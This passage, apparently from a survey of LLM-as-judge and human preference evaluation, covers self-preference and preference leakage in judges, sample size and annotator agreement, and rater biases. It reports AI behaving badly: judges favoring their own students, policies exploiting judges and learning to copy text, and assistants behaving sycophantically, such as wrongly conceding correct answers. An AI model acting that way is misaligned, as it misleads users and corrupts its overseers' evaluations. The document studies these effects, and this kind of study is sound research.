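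Authorship labels can also bias judges. When Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own" instead of another model's, scores rose by 0.43 points, regardless of who had made it. In a similar test on research proposals, overall scores rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but feasibility scores fell. Panickssery and colleagues found that swapping the author labels reversed GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's preferences on one set of summaries but had no clear effect on the other. Most preference training hides authorship, so researchers can avoid the effect of labels. A familiar style is harder to remove, and a policy can learn it from its training data.

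### Preference leakage

A judge can favor a model it has never produced text for, if that model learned from the judge's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call this preference leakage: a judge's bias toward models trained on data from that judge or from a related model. They call the model that learns from the data the student, and distinguish three relations between the data generator and the judge:

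- they are the same model;
- one is derived from the other, by further training or by training on its outputs;
- they belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

The main experiment tested the first relation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, starting from versions without instruction training to limit exposure to other models' outputs. They then used Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 to compare the models fine-tuned on different generators' answers, with the generators as judges.

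Let W(A, B) be the win rate that judge B gives student A, where student A learned from judge A. The preference leakage score for the two judges is:

score = ½ × [(W(A, A) − M(A)) / M(A) + (W(B, B) − M(B)) / M(B)]

M(A) is student A's average win rate under the two judges, and M(B) is student B's. Each half of the score measures how far a judge rates its own student above that student's average, as a proportion of the average.

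Suppose the two students compete directly, with no ties. Judge A gives student A 60% of the wins, and judge B gives it 45%.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Average | Own judge's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A's win rate | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 7.5 / 52.5 = 14.3% |
| Student B's win rate | 40% | 55% | 47.5% | 7.5 / 47.5 = 15.8% |

The score is the average of the last column, about 15%. Changing the judge also shifted student A's win rate by 15 points. When two students compete directly without ties, the score equals this shift divided by 4m(1 − m), where m is student A's average win rate. The divisor is 1 when the students are evenly matched and smaller otherwise.

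The score can't show which judge is biased. If student A truly deserves 60%, judge A is accurate and the whole discrepancy comes from judge B. The score also barely changes if both judges overrate student A by ten points.

The table gives the results, averaged over the two benchmarks.

| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
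| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

For each type of student, both large scores involve Gemini. If each judge simply added a fixed amount to its own student's win rate and the students were evenly matched, the Mistral results would imply that Gemini added about 20 points, GPT-4o about 4 and Llama about −4. The Qwen results give almost the same pattern. Gemini may therefore account for nearly all of the measured leakage.

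But GPT-4o and Llama might also have such similar preferences that each favors the other's student as much as its own, and the score would not detect this. Human labels can help reveal such favoritism. Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model they class as a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. Measured against the human votes, GPT-4 wrongly preferred its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other model, so it can evidently favor its students too.

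### What makes leakage larger or smaller

Li and colleagues ran most of their follow-up tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator derived from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator derived from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

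In the second and third rows, a Mistral model trained on the judge's outputs wrote the training data for a new Mistral model. Most of the bias remained after this second round of distillation, even with different prompts. Training on data from an obscure open model could therefore still pass on the preferences of the frontier model that the open model was distilled from.

The score rose with the share of synthetic data in the training mix, with no threshold below which it disappeared. The smallest students in the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families had the highest scores. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up features that recur often, such as format, but they didn't test this directly.

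The training method made a large difference. The score was 23.6% after supervised fine-tuning on the generator's answers, 5.2% after DPO, and −2.7% when an untuned model saw four sample answers in its prompt. In the DPO test, the researchers first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, and the generators only labeled pairs of responses. A label carries much less information about a model's style than a full answer does, so the low DPO score is reassuring for pipelines in which a model labels responses it didn't write, but it doesn't cover pipelines that also train on the labeler's own text.

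Leakage was smallest for mathematics and larger for writing and programming. It also affected criteria such as fairness more than completeness. This is a problem for preference training, which relies on judges most for tasks that have no answer key.

The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers, scoring between 30% and 53% on a yes-or-no task where guessing would give 50%. But a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the answers did contain distinguishing patterns. The judges could respond to these patterns without being able to identify their source, which fits familiarity better than recognition.

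Rewriting the answers to neutralize their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing format cut it to 9.8%. Rewording alone had little effect on the score for Llama and Gemini (18.8% to 18.2%). Style and format therefore account for part of the leakage, although about half of it remained for GPT and Gemini. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that earlier work had paid little attention to reducing self-preference, and it also explores response style and post-training data as ways to do so on open-ended tasks.

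### One model in three roles

Leakage can occur in several ways in preference optimization, because the same model can write responses for the initial fine-tuning, label the preference pairs, and judge the final win rate. Li and colleagues note that researchers often use GPT-4 for both synthetic data and evaluation.

Suppose model M adds 0.4 to the reward of any answer written in its own style. Before training, 20% of a policy's answers have that style. Fine-tuning on M's responses raises the share to 70%, and training on M's labels raises it to 90%, but the true reward doesn't change. M's average score for the policy rises by 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the trained policy then beats the original about 57% of the time when M is the judge. With a judge that doesn't favor M's style, the win rate would be 50%.

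Most of that rise came from M's responses, so using a different labeler but keeping M's responses would leave much of the problem. The same error also skews comparisons between methods, favoring those that train on M's data over those that train on human data.

Training on a stronger model's data can also produce real gains, which leakage then makes look larger than they are. In AlpacaFarm, human judges confirmed such gains from training on GPT-4's labels. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make policies exploit their judges sooner, though they tested it only in evaluation, not in training.

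### Judges from other families

The simplest remedy is to choose a final judge unrelated to the model that wrote or labeled the data. Li and colleagues' results support this, since leakage fell to 2.8% with an older series from the same family. It is hard to know which models are unrelated, because companies rarely disclose their training data.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found that a judge can favor models from other companies as well as its own captions. Twelve models wrote and scored captions for 4,500 images, and the researchers adjusted the scores for each judge's leniency and each captioning model's average quality. All 12 favored their own captions. LLaVA-1.5 also favored two later LLaVA models that had inherited parts of its training data or components. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, strongly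 favored each other, and the researchers couldn't determine why.

Models can also become more similar without direct copying. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. They found that judges favor models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes this preference for functionally similar models as extending the concern beyond exact self-preference. The most capable judge from another company may therefore share many of the evaluated model's errors, even though the two belong to different model families.

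### Mixed panels

A panel dilutes the bias of any one member. Suppose the judge that trained a student overrates its answers by 0.4, and every other judge overrates them by 0.1 because all the judges favor the same confident manner. A panel of the trainer and four other judges overrates the student by (0.4 + 4 × 0.1)/5, or 0.16, and a panel of five other judges overrates it by 0.1. Adding more judges to the second panel leaves its error at 0.1, just as averaging does not reduce the shared error S.

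Experiments show that combining judges can reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different families on IFEval. The vote lowered self-preference without removing it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Including accurate judges helped more than including many families. Koyama and colleagues' five-model panel greatly reduced the bias toward its members. For example, the standardized score for InternVL2.5's captions fell from 3.03 when the model judged them itself to 0.34 when the panel did. The panel's agreement with human ratings was slightly higher than GPT-4o's on one dataset (56.4 against 56.1) and lower on another (59.0 against 61.5).

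These tests measure whether a panel favors its members, not whether all the members overrate the same answers. Kohli estimated that nine judges from seven families were worth about two independent ones, which suggests that a large shared error can remain. Pombal and colleagues used such a panel as the reference for their medical results, and they note that this makes self-preference look smaller than it is because the reference contains every family's bias.

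A panel is more informative if researchers report each judge's results separately. If the gain is 12 points with the labeler as judge and 5 to 7 points with four outside judges, leakage probably explains part of the difference. If the gain is 12 points with all five, a bias peculiar to the labeler can't explain it, but the policy could still have learned something that every judge overrates.

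## Sample size and annotator agreement in human win-rate studies

Human studies can check whether model judges all overrate the same answers, but most are small, and a small study can miss a real improvement or exaggerate it. Annotators also disagree with one another, which makes a real difference look smaller and limits how often even a perfect judge could agree with them.

### How many comparisons a win rate needs

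Suppose that n comparisons are all independent and the true win rate is near 50%. The measured win rate then has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The measured rate varies around the true one, and 80% of the time it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the conventional minimum, the true win rate therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors above 50%. If δ is the true win rate minus 50%, then:

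δ = 2.80 × 0.5/√n, so n = (1.4/δ)²

Halving the lead quadruples the number of comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed for 80% power | Power with 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 87 | 85% |
| 60% | 196 | 52% |
| 55% | 784 | 17% |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6% |

A study that is too small can also mislead when it finds a significant result. With 100 comparisons, only a measured win rate of about 60% or more counts as a significant win. If the true win rate is 55%, every significant win overstates the model's lead by a factor of about two or more. At a true win rate of 52%, about 13% of the significant results favor the wrong model. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn about both errors in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, and point out that a significant result doesn't show that a study had enough power.

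### The size of published studies

In the same paper, Card and colleagues surveyed human evaluations at EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing. They collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers in which people rated a new model and the best existing one on a numerical scale. People rated 100 items or fewer in 69% of the comparisons and more than 200 in only 18%. Most experiments collected three ratings per item, but 34% didn't report the number.

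To estimate the power of such designs, the researchers took several large datasets in which many people had rated the same texts. They measured how much scores varied between items and between raters, then simulated studies with the same variation. With the variation typical of most of these datasets, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only if the models differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with much less variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

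Typical human studies of summarization are also too small to reliably detect small differences between systems. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, put the typical size at 50 to 100 items. They collected judgments of 12 systems' summaries of 500 news articles and calculated the power of studies of different sizes. They grouped pairs of systems by their difference in ROUGE-1 recall, the percentage of the words in a reference summary that also appear in the system's summary. For systems one or two points apart, 100 articles gave a power of about 20%, and 500 gave about 50%. Studies of the typical size reached 80% only when the systems were more than five points apart.

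Both surveys are several years old and cover scores more than win rates, so current practice in preference training may differ. But small human studies still appear. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) tested how much image generators benefit from the text they write before drawing. A model judge scored images from 0 to 2 and rated those made from a reference description 0.24 points higher than those made from the generator's own reasoning (standard error 0.05). Two annotators checked 40 of the prompts and found a gap of 0.03 (standard error 0.11).

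Xu and colleagues therefore claimed only that the two kinds of text work equally well. They were right not to rely on the judge's figure, but the human study doesn't establish equality, because its 95% interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.25. They report that the judge's estimate lies 2.2 standard errors from the human one, although the rounded figures give 1.9. If the true gap had been 0.24, a study of this size would have detected it only about 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would have required about 66 prompts.

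### Comparisons that are not independent

The formula for n counts independent comparisons, and studies usually have fewer of those than they have ratings. Two ratings of the same pair share whatever is unusual about that pair. For example, if one of the summaries is garbled, both annotators will probably reject it. If ρ is the correlation between two ratings of one pair, and each pair receives k ratings, then:

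effective number of ratings = total ratings / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If two ratings of the same pair have a correlation ρ of 0.28, rating 100 pairs twice each is equivalent to collecting about 156 independent ratings, while rating 200 different pairs once each gives the full 200. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item, which raises power when the number of items is fixed but also increases the total number of ratings. With a fixed budget, covering more items is usually better, though researchers need some double ratings to measure agreement.

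Using few annotators also limits the precision of a win rate, because each annotator brings the same preferences to every pair. Suppose annotators differ in how often they prefer the new model, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A study with four annotators then has a standard error of at least 10/√4, or 5 points, however many pairs they rate. One hundred independent comparisons would give about the same precision.

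Using a single training run per method also limits the evidence. Researchers usually want to show that one method is better than another, but annotators only see responses from particular trained models. Suppose that retraining both models with new random seeds changes the win rate between them by a standard deviation of 4 points. Then 4,900 comparisons between one pair of models would count as only about 150 comparisons between the methods. The variation between runs can be large. Some of Oh and colleagues' policies collapsed, for example, while others trained in the same way did not. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by adding training runs, but not by adding annotators.

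### The agreement ceiling

Annotators also make mistakes. Suppose that one response in each pair is truly better, and each annotator picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Suppose two annotators each independently pick the better response with probability q, so that they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 65% of the time, q is (1 + √0.30)/2, or about 77%. A judge that always picks the better response would then agree with any one annotator only about 77% of the time. A judge's agreement with individual annotators should therefore be compared with this ceiling instead of with 100%.

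The same mistakes pull the measured win rate toward 50%. Annotators correctly record 77.4% of the model's true wins, but they also record 22.6% of its true losses as wins. A true win rate of 60% then appears as 0.6 × 77.4% + 0.4 × 22.6%, or about 55.5%. The lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 5.5, so the number of comparisons needed to detect it rises from 196 to about 650.

Agreement varies a good deal between studies. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time in the evaluations behind their main results. *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 59% for annotators comparing scientific figures that AI agents had rebuilt as PowerPoint slides. The table shows what these and other rates imply when the true win rate is 60%.

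| Agreement between annotators | Agreement ceiling | Measured win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 93% | 58.6% | 265 |
| 73% | 84% | 56.8% | 426 |
| 65% | 77% | 55.5% | 653 |
| 59% | 71% | 54.2% | 1,089 |

Agreement also depends on which responses are compared. Stiennon and colleagues found agreement of about 85% for their best labelers on the easiest comparisons and about 65% for their weakest labelers on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same policy. Comparisons between two good training methods are mostly hard, so the labels are noisiest when the difference between the methods is already small.

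The 77% ceiling is the highest that 65% agreement allows, because it assumes that every pair is equally difficult. If all annotators instead judge the same 30% of pairs correctly and guess on the other 70%, two annotators still agree 65% of the time, but each also agrees with a perfect judge only 65% of the time. A true win rate of 60% on both kinds of pair then appears as 53%, and detecting it takes about 2,200 comparisons. Intermediate cases have ceilings between 65% and 77%.

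In Stiennon and colleagues' study, taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% expected if all pairs were equally difficult and researchers were as accurate as labelers. If labelers had been guessing on the pairs that caused the disagreement, a majority vote wouldn't have helped. The ceiling for their data is therefore probably near the top of the possible range.

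### Error or taste

These calculations assume that each pair has a correct label, but people may disagree because they want different things. If one reader wants a brief summary and another wants a complete one, they can choose differently without either being wrong. In that case, the measured 55.5% is the true win rate among these readers, not a 60% rate lowered by labeling errors. Telling 55.5% from an even split still takes about 650 comparisons.

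Under this reading, the ceiling on a judge's agreement with people also stays the same. If 77% of people prefer the same response in each pair, a judge that gives one verdict per pair can at best choose the majority's favorite, which matches a randomly chosen person's choice 77% of the time. But the remaining 23% now represents people who prefer the other response. Who the annotators are also matters more, since a different group could have a different true win rate.

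The best evidence that some disagreement is error comes from the researchers in Stiennon et al. They agreed with one another 73% of the time, but about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons. Discussion can correct an oversight or settle what the criteria mean, but it shouldn't remove a real difference in taste. However, agreement may also have risen because colleagues deferred to one another. The paper calls the comparisons "quite difficult and subjective". It describes what makes a good summary as fairly straightforward, but predicts disagreement about more complex tasks. For those tasks, it recommends hiring labelers from the groups the model will affect, instead of treating the researchers' labels as the standard.

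Liu and colleagues had annotators score summaries on how much they liked them without seeing the article, and separately on how well they covered the article's important information. In a case study of four annotators, a person's coverage scores had an average correlation of 0.40 with their own liking scores, but only 0.19 with other people's coverage scores. Stable personal preferences therefore seem to explain part of the disagreement between annotators, though each annotator rated only about 20 articles. A stable preference can also be a systematic mistake, such as rewarding length when asked about coverage.

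Annotators can agree much more when they are asked a narrower question. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.22 when annotators scored coverage, but 0.76 when they only had to say whether a summary contained a particular fact from a reference summary. Yet the scores from the two methods had a correlation of −0.09 across the 12 systems, so the narrower question was measuring something different.

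Researchers can separate error from taste more directly by showing annotators the same pair again some weeks later, because random error will often change an annotator's answer and a settled preference will not.

### The DPO human study

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, used GPT-4 win rates for their main results on summaries and dialogue, and checked GPT-4's judgments against people's on the summaries. They recruited 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, and mostly computer scientists. Each volunteer compared 25 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The baseline was a policy trained with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF at the time, and sampled at temperature 0, so it always chose its most likely next word. The researchers compared it with DPO, the supervised model that training started from, and PPO sampled much more randomly,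 at temperature 1.

GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important points. The concise prompt also told GPT-4 to consider whether the summary left out unimportant details.

| | DPO | Supervised model | PPO, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Win rate, GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
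| Win rate, GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People agree with each other | 65% | not measured | 87% |
| GPT-4 agrees with people, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 agrees with people, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |

People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The 272 judgments covered about 150 pairs, and two volunteers rated most of the pairs. They agreed 65% of the time, compared with the 51% expected from independent ratings at a 58% win rate. This implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.28 between two ratings of the same pair. The judgments therefore provide about as much information as 217 independent ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 65% for the win rate. This is evidence that these volunteers preferred DPO, but the lead could be very small.

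The interval also leaves out differences between volunteers. The published counts imply that each volunteer judged only one of the three matchups, so the DPO result comes from eleven people. If their rates of preferring DPO varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interval would widen to about 49% to 67%, which includes an even split. The interval also doesn't account for how much the result might change if the researchers retrained either policy.

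GPT-4 ranked DPO behind PPO with the simple prompt and ahead with the concise one. Over about 150 pairs, each win rate has a standard error of about four points, so neither differs significantly from 50%. But a researcher who chose the prompt that agreed more often with people in this matchup would have picked the simple one (70% to 67%) and reported that PPO was better. The difference in agreement is about eight judgments and could easily be due to chance.

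The direction of the disagreements explains this. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 differed from people on 30% of judgments, or about 82. If both win rates cover the same judgments, an 11-point gap means that the person chose DPO and GPT-4 chose PPO in about 56 of these, and the reverse happened in about 26. Even after allowing for the double ratings, the difference between 56 and 26 is nearly three standard errors. With the concise prompt, the split was about 50 to 39, which could be chance. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the concise prompt because they had noticed that GPT-4, when given the simple one, preferred longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

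Noise in the human labels can't explain the 11-point gap, since it would move people's win rate toward 50%, and theirs was further from 50% than GPT-4's. Noise may explain the result for the supervised model, which had a win rate of 32% from GPT-4 with the concise prompt and 43% from people, with an interval from about 34% to 52%. If 32% were correct and each volunteer were right 77% of the time, people would have reported about 40%, well within the margin of error of 43%. GPT-4 may therefore have been closer to the truth than the volunteers, or it may have overrated PPO again. Only one person rated each of these pairs, so the study can't show how accurate the volunteers were.

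The choice between human and GPT-4 judges affects the evidence that preference training improved the model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, PPO's reward is 0.28 higher than the supervised model's when calculated from people's verdicts, 0.75 higher from GPT-4's verdicts with the concise prompt, and 0.99 higher from GPT-4's with the simple prompt. Based on people's verdicts alone, PPO might not have improved on the supervised model.

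### When a judge matches human agreement

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was a reasonable proxy because it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Many papers validate their judges this way. The argument works if the judge's errors are as likely to favor one model as the other, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they are.

Suppose the tested model truly wins 60% of the time, and annotators and two model judges are each right 77% of the time. Each judge then agrees with annotators on 65% of pairs, as often as annotators agree with each other. The first judge errs equally often on pairs the tested model truly wins and pairs it truly loses, which gives a win rate of 55.5%. The second errs only on pairs the tested model truly wins, perhaps because that model's better responses are shorter, which gives a win rate of 37%. Both judges pass the test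 of matching agreement between annotators, but the second ranks the wrong model higher. In general, a judge that disagrees with people on 30% of pairs can give a win rate up to 30 points away from theirs.

A reward model trained by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers almost as often as labelers agreed with each other, but it had a bias toward longer summaries that was not visible in the overall agreement rates. On news summaries, it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% between labelers. In another test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model preferred the improved version 83% of the time, compared with 84% for other people. When the edit made the summary shorter, those rates fell to 63% for the model and 76% for people.

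Agreement can also fall when the policy changes. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between the supervised model's summaries, but only about 50%, no better than guessing, when the summaries came from the model trained on human feedback.

Fan and colleagues compared ten combinations of model, software and workflow for making slides. GPT-5.4 scored the slides out of 100, and its average scores for the ten combinations had a correlation of 0.96 with ratings derived from 4,270 human judgments. On individual pairs of slides, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 72% of the time, but the rate varied with the gap between its two scores.

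| Gap between GPT-5.4's scores | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 47% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70% |
| 10 points or more | 87% |

GPT-5.4's 72% agreement with annotators is well above the 59% agreement between annotators, and slightly above the 71% ceiling that the 59% implies. Taken literally, this would make GPT-5.4 a perfect judge. But the 72% and the 59% may not be comparable, because the 72% excludes ties, which made up 30% of the human judgments. If the 59% includes ties, it is too low for this comparison.

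People and GPT-5.4 also disagreed on two of the five combinations of model and software, where people preferred the specialized workflow's slides but GPT-5.4 scored that workflow two to three points lower. Fan and colleagues explain that people rewarded how the slides looked, while the judge also took off points when the shapes and connectors could no longer be edited. They treat the high correlation as weak evidence about close pairs, which are the usual kind in preference training.

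A better validation reports separately how often people chose the tested model and the judge did not, and how often the reverse happened. The difference between the two shares is the judge's error in the win rate relative to people. If a judge disagrees with people on a third of pairs, detecting a five-point error with 80% power takes about 1,035 independent human judgments, more than the 784 needed to detect a 55% win rate with people alone. Validating a judge to this standard saves money only if researchers can reuse it for many comparisons in which its bias stays the same, or if they use the labels to correct its scores.

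## What human raters reward by mistake

A larger human study estimates raters' preferences more precisely, but it can't correct a mistake that most raters make. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, encountered such a mistake when they trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. For each task, they collected about 60,000 labels, each recording which of four summaries a paid labeler picked as best. They then had three labelers compare the model's summary with the original poster's on each of 1,024 Reddit posts, and the model's won 96% of the time.

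The trained model won mostly by copying whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Labelers slightly preferred the even cruder method of copying the first three sentences of a post, which beat the trained model 55% of the time and the posters' own summaries 97% of the time.

Copying does make a summary more accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and found 26 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained only to imitate the posters. The instructions told labelers to penalize invented information and didn't mention copying. But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers also preferred copied text to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that some labelers worked faster by using copying as a test of accuracy.

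The agreement rates suggest that the labelers had a standard of their own. If they had made the researchers' choice some of the time and guessed the rest of the time, they would have agreed with the researchers at least as often as with one another. That happened on a simpler task, picking the happiest continuation of a story, where they agreed with the researchers 44% of the time and with one another 38% of the time (guessing gives 25%). On Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38%. The researchers labeled only 100 comparisons per task, so the eight-point gap could be due to chance.

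Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers whose judgments trained it. A high win rate from those labelers shows that the model has learned what they reward, but not whether they reward what the designers want. In the shared-error model, the labelers' preference for copying is part of S, and it raises both the training reward and the human win rate.

### Training the raters

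Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, changed how they worked with labelers. The earlier project had collected labels continuously during training, which left little time to catch bad ones, so they switched to large batches. New labelers were paid for a training round, where they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

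Labelers also had to write down what they thought each summary meant before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who knew the post might miss. Most batches included a comparison between the same two sources of summaries, so the team could see whether the labelers' standards were drifting.

The preference for copying largely disappeared on Reddit posts. Simple copying now did poorly with labelers, and the larger model trained on their feedback shared 46% of its word pairs with the posts, slightly less than the 49% for its supervised counterpart. The new project also used larger models and filtered out very short reference summaries, so better-trained raters may not explain the whole change.

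For news, the trained labelers still preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. The researchers read 20 cases in which this preference was strong and decided that it was partly justified, because they had overestimated the reference summaries. Of those 20 summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article, probably because news sites had written them as highlights for readers who could see the headline.

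Monitoring raters' agreement with researchers can only remove errors that the researchers don't share. It works best on tasks the researchers can judge well, such as summarizing a short post.

### Confident errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone hides its factual errors. The researchers gave five language models hidden instructions to answer assertively, cautiously, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 outputs, including some written without a style instruction. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the outputs, and another scored overall quality. The researchers also carefully checked 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

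| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors, even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Their error counts also ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers' counts. If each factual error takes one point off an answer's score, assertive answers should score 0.12 points lower than cautious ones on average by the researchers' count, but 0.05 points higher by the crowdworkers' count.

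A majority vote can make raters' mistakes more frequent. If each rater has an 80% chance of preferring a confident wrong answer to a correct one, a majority of three independent raters will prefer the wrong answer about 90% of the time.

Judging from the percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers in each tone, so the assertive answers may not really have contained more errors than the cautious ones. The evidence that tone affected the crowdworkers is stronger. They undercounted errors by 22 percentage points in assertive answers and 5 in cautious ones, a difference of more than two standard errors. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they don't claim their labels are unbiased.

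A rater's general impression of an answer can affect how they rate a specific quality. When Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers an answer next to the wrong question, the crowdworkers rated it as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the question.

Overall quality scores correlated with perceived assertiveness at 0.68. Llama 2, the only model in the study trained with RLHF on its own outputs, was more assertive than the others at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary because the models differed in other ways. The models are all obsolete now, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The raters' mistakes matter more here because people still have limited time to check facts.

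### Agreement with the user

Raters may also reward an answer for agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy, the tendency of models to seek approval in unwanted ways, in five assistants of the time. Claude 1.3, for example, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

To see whether human labels encouraged this, they took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on those features correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

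Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which response human raters preferred, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response with a 56% chance of winning has a reward 0.24 higher than its rival's. That difference is small in one comparison, but a policy trained on such a reward scores higher by agreeing with the user whenever agreement lowers the reward from other qualities by less than 0.24.

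When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. Best-of-n sampling gave less truthful answers with this reward model than with a version whose prompt included a request for truthful answers. In a direct test, people usually but not always preferred a truthful correction to a well-written answer that confirmed a user's mistake.

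Agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault, so counting every preference for agreement overstates the problem. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a model judge, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. They did this for HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset of choices collected from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the one that agreed more with the user, minus how often it was the one that agreed less.

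| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

On HH-RLHF, most of this preference for agreement looks harmless, since it was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. But Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement most where it was least appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them. They add that a model trained on a dataset full of valid claims could still learn to associate agreement with reward in general.

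These figures don't isolate the effect of agreement, because the more agreeable response could also have been better written. They also rely on a model's judgments of which claims are valid. The judge matched people's verdicts on about 92% of test cases, and results from two other judges had the same overall direction, but all three could make the same errors on contested moral questions.

### Three candidates for the true reward

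Someone could reply that human preference is the target of preference training, so a human win rate can't be wrong about it. Whether this is right depends on which preference the designers mean. There are at least three candidates for the true reward:

- immediate preference, or which answer a person picks after reading both;
- considered preference, or which answer the same person would pick after checking the claims and thinking them over;
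- benefit to the user, or which answer leaves the person who asked better off.

A tenant whose lease requires 60 days' notice might ask how much notice to give before moving out. One answer confidently says 30 days. The other says it is probably 60 and suggests checking the lease. The tenant may prefer the first answer until they check the lease and see that following the second would avoid paying an extra month's rent.

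Even after careful thought, people can also prefer something that benefits them less. A writer who knows that a poem has weaknesses might still prefer praise to criticism, although the criticism would improve the next poem.

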